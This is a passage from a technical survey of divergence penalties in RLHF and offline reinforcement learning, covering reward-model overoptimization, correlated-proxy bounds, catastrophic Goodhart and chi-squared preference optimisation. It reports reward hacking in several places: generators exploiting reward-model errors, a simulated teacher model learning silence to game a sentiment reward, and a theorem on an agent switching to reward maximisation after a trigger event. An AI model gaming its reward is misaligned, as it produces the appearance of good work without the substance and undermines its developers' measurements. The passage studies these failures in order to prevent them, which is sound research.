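Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by solving this formula for r and substituting it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training approaches the optimum by sampling answers and updating the generator.

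In the earlier example, 5% of an assistant's reference answers were apologies, and the reward model overrated apologies by 2 points. If the reference model reproduces those proportions, the optimal generator apologises 12.5% of the time with β = 2, 28% with β = 1 and 74% with β = 0.5. An answer that really was 2 points better would gain as much, because the penalty limits how strongly the generator responds to the scores whether they are right or wrong.

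A discriminator whose reward is its logit leads to the same formula. Its average reward is the negative of the reverse KL from the data, so the optimum is the data distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised. The two methods differ only in their reference and in how they estimate the distance from it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference stays impossible. In practice a language model gives every token some probability, so the penalty discourages strange text but does not rule it out. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference becomes equally likely if its score is 13.8β higher.

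### Calculating the penalty token by token

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one charge per token:

β · [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. If the generator gives a token probability 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.3, the penalty is 1.1β. If the generator gives 0.1 and the reference 0.2, the penalty is −0.69β, which adds to the reward. The total penalty for a single answer can therefore be negative, but its average over the generator's answers is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the last token.

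Computing the KL penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token, so a developer who has only samples must first fit a model to them or use a discriminator. The penalty avoids the problems of adversarial training because the reference model stays frozen.

### From KL control to human feedback

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that write melodies. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following hand-written rules of composition. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so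 far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options at each step.

They also tried rewarding each note's log-probability under the frozen copy without subtracting its log-probability under the generator. The optimal policy for that reward always chooses the single best continuation. The subtracted term in the KL version rewards variety, so the optimal policy for that version still samples from many continuations.

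In a second experiment, on molecules, the penalty worked less well. The trained network produced simplistic molecules with too much carbon, and their average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 even though this score was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues partly blame the prior, under which carbon is very likely. A KL penalty is small for outputs that are already common in the reference, even when they exploit the evaluator.

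Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written rules with a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. OpenAI researchers combined such a model with a KL penalty in 2019 and used both to train summarisers in 2020. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the per-token penalty to the summarisation work.

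### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a generator moves away from its reference. A reward model with six billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised generators against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, called the gold reward. Their GPT-3 models are long out of date, but later studies still test the curves they fitted.

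They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n from the reference. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B for fitted constants, the gain in gold reward was

best-of-n: d(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d(A − B·log d)

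Both curves rise and then fall. According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold rewards. A generator five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

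Simple random error can't explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a small model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the gold reward, though by less than the scores rise. The errors must have some other form, such as growing larger for unusual answers.

The KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, whatever the value of β. A larger β only made training settle earlier, so the effect on gold reward was like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalised runs did score higher on the small reward model at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend on their training settings, and their algorithm already limited how far the generator could move in each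 update.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train the generator directly on pairs of answers. The reinforcement-learning formula predicted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### How far the data allows a generator to move

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the reference is at most

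σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The model treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n). A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, which gives the first limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, which gives the second. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so that ten times as many comparisons justify 2.3 more nats.

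To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and fitted smaller ones to M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each small model they recorded the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and only tests with larger reward models distinguished the two logarithmic curves. Returns diminish steeply under both. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only 37%.

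The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. The construction that comes close to the limit uses an evaluator that draws the best possible conclusions from the data, and with such an evaluator a larger budget never hurts. So the fall in real experiments must come from reward models that extrapolate badly. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and the closed-form optimum, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers. They leave training a policy to future work. Some developers have dropped the penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, or periodically reset its reference, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

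### Behaviour regularisation in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is a log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and the behaviour policy is whatever produced it. The learned evaluator is usually a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate towards a target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

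where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is slightly below 1. If a′ is unlike anything in the log, no data corrects its Q-value, and an overestimate there spreads back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 1 at every step adds up to 100. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. Its Q-values became large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and more data did not help.

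Policy constraints restrict which actions the policy can choose. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduces batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which fits a generative model to the logged actions. In each state, BCQ samples several actions from this model, adjusts each within a small range, and takes the one with the highest Q-value. BEAR, by Kumar and colleagues, limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the policy's actions and the logged ones. MMD adds the average similarity within each of two samples and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

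*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) presents BRAC, a common framework for these methods that subtracts λ times a chosen divergence as a penalty. A developer can apply the penalty only when updating the policy, or also in the target for Q. If the target includes the penalty, the policy also learns to avoid states where it would later have to depart from the data.

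Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the evaluator instead. A typical version adds this term to the loss for Q:

λ · (E[Q(s, a)] for the policy's actions − E[Q(s, a)] for the logged actions)

Minimising the term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of logged actions. This is the source critic's objective, so the Q-function partly learns to distinguish logged actions from the policy's. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the usual loss holds the values of logged actions in place, so the term mostly lowers inflated values of other actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting estimate of a policy's value is no higher than its true value.

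CQL underestimates values by an amount that depends on the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy, according to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It therefore penalises rare actions heavily even when they are good. In that paper's tests on mixtures of expert and random data, CQL did worse as the share of random data grew.

The simplest method, TD3+BC, adds a behavioural-cloning term to an existing algorithm, TD3. In effect the policy maximises Q(s, π(s)) − λ(π(s) − a)², where a is the logged action. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this one change matched the best of the more elaborate methods. However, the squared distance can favour a bad action when good actions differ. If half of the logged drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the cloning term is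 smallest for the average of the two actions, which steers into the obstacle.

### Matching the distribution or staying within its support

A distribution constraint keeps the policy's probabilities close to the data's. A support constraint forbids actions whose probability in the data is below a cut-off and lets the policy choose freely among the rest.

Suppose a courier's log shows that drivers at one junction took route A 5% of the time, route B 45% and route C 50%. The true rewards of these routes are 10, 4 and 2. No driver has tried route D, which has a true reward of 0, but a model fitted to the log gives it a probability of 0.01%. The evaluator predicts the rewards of A, B and C correctly but predicts 15 for D.

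| Method | A | B | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the log | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0% | 3.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 17% | 47% | 35% | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.3 | 83% | 7% | 2% | 8% | 8.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0.2 |
| Support constraint, cut-off 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the courier on mediocre routes because they are common, and a weak one lets D dominate. The best value, about 1.3, does fairly well, but finding it requires knowing the true rewards. The support constraint reaches 10 with any cut-off between 0.01% and 5%.

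According to *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022), one well-chosen penalty strength can work in a single state but can fail across many. Its example is a robot that passes through a narrow room, where the logged actions hardly vary, and a wide room, where they vary a lot. A penalty strong enough to keep the robot safe in the narrow room makes it copy the aimless variety of actions in the wide one. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with data from a nearly random policy. A policy that matches the distribution of this data also behaves almost randomly, even if the data contains enough information to learn a good policy.

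However, a support constraint does not protect against the evaluator's errors within the support. Apologies made up 5% of the reference in the earlier example, so a cut-off of 1% would let the generator apologise every time, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 would hold apologies at 28%. The case for support constraints depends on the evaluator being about as accurate for rare reference outputs as for common ones, even though it has seen fewer rare ones.

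### Whether a trained discriminator is worth the trouble

Wu, Tucker and Nachum used BRAC to directly compare divergences estimated with and without a discriminator. They estimated KL and MMD from a cloned policy, a model fitted to the logged actions, and KL and Wasserstein distance with a trained discriminator. They tested all four on four types of simulated robot, with five datasets of a million steps for each type, and searched over six learning rates and five regularisation strengths for every method.

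All four clearly improved on the policy behind the data, and none was consistently better than the others. The discriminator versions were more sensitive to their settings, possibly because adversarial training is more complex. That sensitivity is a problem for an offline developer, who can't try each setting on the real system, and learned Q-values were a poor guide to which settings worked. When a cloned policy is easy to fit, these results give no reason to train a discriminator.

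However, the actions in these tests were short lists of numbers, which makes a cloned policy relatively easy to fit. The alternatives have weaknesses too. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that MMD can penalise unseen actions too weakly when the logged actions form several clusters, and that estimates of KL from samples are noisy and take a lot of computation.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum also briefly tried divergences designed for support constraints and saw no clear benefit. They suspected that the noise in their data had produced varied states rather than varied actions within each state, and expected that support constraints might matter more on other data. Later experiments on different data supported this view.

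### An adversarial support constraint

In *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Vuong, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain that training a policy to fool a discriminator conflicts with maximising reward, because to fool it completely the policy must reproduce every action in the data, including the bad ones. Their method, DASCO, adds a second generator and gives the discriminator an even mixture of actions from the policy and the second generator. The policy can then concentrate on good actions while the second generator produces the rest. If the policy takes actions that aren't in the data, the second generator can't compensate, and the discriminator detects the difference.

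In the DASCO analysis, the mixture matches the data at the optimum. Because the policy supplies half of the mixture, it can give no action more than twice its probability in the data. DASCO is therefore much stricter than a true support constraint. The courier could take route A only 10% of the time and route B the other 90%, for a reward of 4.6. Giving the policy a larger share of the mixture would tighten the limit, and a smaller share would relax it.

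A second safeguard multiplies each action's Q-value by the ratio of the discriminator's output for that action to its output for the logged action. An action that looks unfamiliar then has less influence on the policy, even if its estimated value is high.

Vuong and colleagues tested DASCO on a simulated four-legged robot navigating mazes. To make the data more realistic, they added noise and bias that varied from place to place. Over four such datasets, DASCO scored 295 in total, compared with 234 for CQL and 172 for IQL, a method that learns only from actions in the dataset. Most of the advantage over CQL came from the two medium-sized mazes. In the large ones, the gaps were only 2 and 4 points, with standard deviations of 2 to 6 over three runs. On six walking and running datasets with plenty of good examples, DASCO scored slightly higher than CQL, 535 to 523.

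Removing the second generator lowered scores by 9 to 16 points on the four datasets tested. Removing the step that multiplies Q-values by the discriminator's output lowered scores by only 3 or 4 points on two running and hopping datasets, but it reduced the scores on two large mazes from 64 and 74 to zero. The researchers chose the best version of each method by testing it in the real simulator, which a developer working offline could not do.

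### A support constraint for language models

Dai and colleagues brought support constraints to language models with behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). BSPO uses the reward model's training data as its reference, rather than the model where optimisation started. They keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the same answers as the part that gives scores. A token is unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001. BSPO assigns a low value of −15 to continuing after such a token and leaves all other values unchanged.

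Dai and colleagues tested whether support identifies where a reward model is reliable. They collected answers from three ordinary training runs and compared each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, using a larger reward model to judge which was better. When every token was supported, the small reward model agreed with the larger one 72% to 76% of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test set. When some tokens were unsupported, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%.

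In their main experiments, gold reward kept rising under BSPO at KL divergences where it had already fallen under a KL penalty. They attribute this to a mismatch between the outputs close to the starting model and the outputs that the reward model scores accurately. In a further test judged by GPT-4o, after 158 steps, BSPO's answers beat the starting model's 62% of the time, against 52% for a method that takes the lowest score from several reward models and 47% for unconstrained training. That test did not include a KL penalty.

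BSPO checks tokens one at a time, so it can miss answers that are strange as a whole. A hundred consecutive tokens with a probability of 0.001 each would all pass, although the reference would almost never produce the full sequence. A repeated apology would also pass if apologies occur in the training data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that this model may be unable to reliably judge any answer to an unfamiliar prompt.

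### Requirements and tuning

The table sets these methods beside the discriminator penalties of the previous section.

| Family | What it needs | What it limits | How developers tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator penalty | Samples from the reference, adversarial training | A divergence that depends on the reward formula, or Wasserstein distance | Weight λ or a distance limit, plus the discriminator's own settings |
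| KL penalty | The reference model's probability for every output | Reverse KL from the reference model | β, a KL budget or early stopping |
| Policy constraints (BCQ, BEAR, BRAC) | Logged actions, usually with a model fitted to them | Distance between the policy's actions and logged ones in each state | Size of permitted adjustments, a distance limit or a weight |
| Pessimistic values (CQL) | Logged actions and rewards | Estimated value of actions that are rare in the data | Weight of the pessimistic term |
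| Cloning term (TD3+BC) | Logged actions | Squared distance from the logged action | Weight relative to the Q-value |
| Adversarial support constraint (DASCO) | Logged actions, a discriminator and a second generator | Probability of each action, to at most twice its share of the data | The policy's share of the mixture, plus the discriminator's own settings |
| Behaviour-supported values (BSPO) | The reward model's training data and a next-token predictor | Tokens that are very unlikely in that data | Probability cut-off and the value given to unsupported tokens |

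## What theory guarantees about the true objective

Keeping a generator near its reference is worthwhile only if it protects performance on the true objective, which developers usually can't measure during training. Whether it does depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed and which divergence the developer limits. The most useful guarantees so far are for the chi-squared divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes KL as the most popular choice for language models as of 2026, but the protection it gives has provable gaps.

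### Correlated proxies

Any guarantee needs an assumption about the evaluator, since optimising scores unrelated to the true objective can't be expected to help. Earlier assumptions were too strict. Under a 2022 definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, an evaluator is "unhackable" only if it matches the true reward up to scaling. Other researchers assumed that the evaluator's error never exceeds a fixed amount, but real evaluators can be wrong by any amount on strange inputs.

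Laidlaw and colleagues call an evaluator an r-correlated proxy if its scores have a correlation of r with the true rewards, where r is above zero. They measure the correlation only over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They define reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy. This threshold is lenient, since the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured would count as hacking only once the generator earned less than the reference policy.

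One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars join human drivers on a motorway. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy optimised for average speed stops a car on the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind the stopped car wait indefinitely.

Ordinary supervised learning can produce a proxy that correlates with the true reward. If an evaluator's mean squared error on the reference distribution is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, that correlation is at least 0.8.

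### A lower bound on true improvement

Measure each policy's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, using the spread of the proxy or true reward under the reference. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

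Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. The square-root term, √((1 − r²)χ²), is 0.6, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the term is 1.2, and the theorem guarantees a true gain only when the proxy gain exceeds 1.2 standard deviations.

Half a standard deviation is also the best this theorem can offer when χ² is 1, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

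true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This raises the guarantee in the first example from 0.5 to 0.8. However, both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, so the sharper bound gives larger guarantees without covering more cases.

| Correlation r | Share of the largest possible proxy gain needed for any guarantee | Best guarantee when χ² = 1, Laidlaw and colleagues | Best guarantee when χ² = 1, Liu and colleagues |
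|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.72 | 0.95 |

We can check the original theorem on the first section's worked example, where a straight line predicted the quality of designs with x between 0 and 4. On that range, the line's correlation with true quality is about 0.995. A generator that makes only designs between 3.5 and 4 has a χ² of 7 and a proxy gain of 1.52 standard deviations. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 1.25, and the actual gain is 1.36. For a generator that makes designs at x = 14, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, despite the nearly perfect correlation between 0 and 4.

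### What the bound leaves open

The theorem applies only to policies that stick to actions the reference policy sometimes takes, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement that requires a new action.

A developer also needs to know r, and measuring it requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The theorem implies a regularisation strength of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy, so overestimating r makes the penalty too weak. Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

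The theorem also does not guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy makes the bound positive. For every such r, they also construct a case where maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. Exact maximisation always prevents reward hacking as they define it. The reference policy has a bound of zero, so the maximum can't be lower, and the true gain can't be negative.

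Another approach changes the evaluator so that it is safe to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable under this definition, meaning that the proxy's optimal policy does at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy.

### Limits on actions and on the states reached

The theorem compares occupancy measures. Many penalties instead compare the two policies' action choices in each state, which is easier to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such penalties can't provide a similar guarantee. For any f-divergence, any way of scaling it and any r below 1, they construct an environment where a policy improves the penalised objective while earning less true reward than the reference policy.

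The construction relies on small changes that accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a bad state. The evaluator wrongly scores the bad state higher, but its scores are accurate in enough other situations to keep its overall correlation at r. A new policy raises the chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in the safe state is only 0.004 nats per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. Making both chances smaller and the time horizon longer reduces the average penalty towards zero, while the shift towards the bad state stays about the same.

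Adding up the divergence over the whole episode is safer than averaging it over steps, because the (discounted) total is never less than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. In this example, the total stays at about 0.13 nats however small the chance of moving becomes.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, divergence measured over actions equals divergence measured over states, because the answer is one action and has no effect on which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences are also equal when each token counts as a separate action, because each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens.

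Agents that use tools or hold long conversations don't meet these conditions. Users and websites respond unpredictably, and many sequences of actions can lead to the same state, such as a deleted file. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expected the choice between the two kinds of penalty to matter once developers trained language models as agents.

### Rare outputs and heavy-tailed errors

Chi-squared penalises outputs that are rare under the reference much more heavily than KL does, because it averages the density ratio rather than its logarithm. If an answer is a million times more likely under the generator than under the reference, each occurrence contributes about 14 to the KL average and a million to the chi-squared average.

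This matters most when an evaluator makes rare but very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies evaluators whose scores have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. It proves that a generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference stays arbitrarily close to zero.

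Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference. The generator raises this chance to 10/t and otherwise copies the reference, which increases its average score by about 15. When t is a million, only one output in 100,000 changes, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. A larger t gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence. If scores are normally distributed, the same change produces a divergence of about 5t nats, which grows with t.

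If the extreme scores are errors, the generator's true quality is about the same as the reference's, because almost all its outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Changing β doesn't help, because with unbounded heavy-tailed scores the normalising sum in the closed-form solution is infinite for every β, so no optimal generator exists. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence in the example is about 100 million, so any reasonable limit on it would prevent the change.

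A KL penalty does work under more favourable conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal generator's true quality rises without limit as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, provided that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues observed gold reward falling, which suggests that real reward models violate at least one of these conditions. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent.

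Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring text also turned up no strong counterexample, since the best text it found was extremely unlikely under the reference model. Producing that text 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A bounded score also prevents the unlimited version of the problem, although a very high bound may leave plenty of room for a milder version.

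*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to Rényi divergences, a family that penalises large density ratios more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). The paper proves that a fixed limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how much the evaluator's score can rise, even for some heavy-tailed distributions. This doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true objective.

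### When the reference is only an imitation

A penalty can also fail because its reference model is inaccurate. Developers may want an agent to behave like people they trust, but they usually have only a model that imitates those people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitator in KL divergence without staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million because its training data doesn't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has infinite KL divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

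Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every possible program, halving a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts human behaviour well can be modified by adding an instruction to start pursuing near-maximal reward once some event occurs. If that event has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour one over the other.

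If the extra instruction took only 20 bits, the modified program would have about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event occurred, the agent could follow the modified program from then on with a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. A real instruction would be longer, but its length doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. More training data helps very little, because new events with short descriptions keep occurring. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues argue it often would be.

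Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, which had been trained only to predict text. A copy was trained to play a teacher and rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, with the original as the reference. When KL divergence was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the reference model also predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same with less success. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained versions' 85% of the time for the smaller limit and 89% for the larger one.

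A KL limit works if the reference is the trusted policy itself, because any finite limit rules out whatever that policy never does. When only an imitation of that policy is available, Cohen and colleagues propose a substitute based on the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and queries the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while another gives each 0.5, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

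As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. An agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. In a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients, it asked about 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. That example had about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to do the same for a language model.

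### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a generator on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the closed-form solution for the KL penalty to treat β times the logarithm of the density ratio as an answer's reward, up to a constant. It then trains the generator to give preferred answers higher rewards.

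Chi-squared preference optimisation replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal generator under the KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times more likely than the reference does. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

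The theorem bounds how far the trained generator's true reward can fall short of any other policy's. With n pairs of answers, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n). Here C is the ratio of the other policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the other policy's answers, which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence between the two. In the earlier courier example, route A made up 5% of the log, so a policy that always takes it has a C of 20. A policy that always gives an answer the reference gives once in 1,000 times has a C of 1,000, so the same guarantee takes 50 times as much data. Standard DPO lacks this protection because its error depends on the least well-covered policy that the model can represent, even when the data covers a good policy well.

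The theorem assumes preferences follow a standard formula based on differences in reward, and that the model can represent the optimal generator. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5, so it is more useful for showing how errors shrink than for calculating their size. The best β depends on the unknown true reward. Huang and colleagues show that a β chosen without knowing that reward still works, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to C instead of its square root.

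### What carries over to a trained discriminator

These theorems assume that developers know the density ratio. Developers can calculate it when the reference is an earlier language model, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their language-model experiments. For a dataset or an occupancy measure, they usually have to estimate it with a discriminator.

Whether the theory applies depends on the reward formula. None of the four common discriminator rewards described earlier corresponds to chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, all four corresponding divergences would be below 0.001, so each has the same weakness as KL. To penalise chi-squared, a developer has to penalise the estimated density ratio itself, (1 − D)/D, as Laidlaw and colleagues do in their algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

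As the apology example showed, a small error in D can greatly change an estimate of χ², and an underestimate can create a false guarantee. Suppose r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.1 and the true χ² is 4. The theorem then guarantees no true gain, but if the discriminator's estimate of χ² is 2, the formula appears to guarantee a gain of 0.3 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the average error in the estimated ratio shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data. They average over the reference distribution, which gives little weight to the outputs that matter most. Suppose one kind of output makes up one in a million reference examples and 1% of the generator's outputs. Its density ratio is 10,000, and it adds 100 to χ². A discriminator that missed it completely, giving it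 a ratio of 1, would have an average error of only 0.01.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their discriminator's output with the exact log ratio in a simulation of blood glucose control, and the two matched closely. But they had to cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². These steps keep training stable, but they make the theorem apply less directly, because a capped penalty can't fully offset a very large overestimate and the discarded values may account for most of the divergence.

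A discriminator with limited capacity may detect only some features of an output. It can then at best measure the divergence between the distributions of those features, which is never larger than the full divergence. The theorem still holds with this smaller divergence if the evaluator's score and the true reward both depend only on those features. For example, the divergence between state distributions is enough when neither the score nor the true reward depends on the action. The theorem would not hold for the short story descriptions that Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator if a story's true quality also depended on details the descriptions left out.

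Where the reference has no data, the true density ratio is infinite, but a trained network still gives a finite estimate. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO sometimes visited states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. They attributed this to too few discriminator updates, and more updates greatly reduced the problem. They detected no such visits in two environments, but could not tell whether there were none or the discriminator had missed them.

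A source critic can give a finite distance even where there is no data, but a guarantee then requires a different assumption, that the evaluator's error changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true gain is then at least the predicted gain minus L times the Wasserstein distance. A developer can't verify L outside the range of the data. In the straight-line example, the slope of the error is at most 4 between x = 0 and x = 4. A developer who assumed this limit held everywhere would conclude that moving from x = 4 to x = 14 must improve quality by at least 60 points, when it actually lowers quality by 40.

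## Experiments in offline design of molecules, proteins and robots

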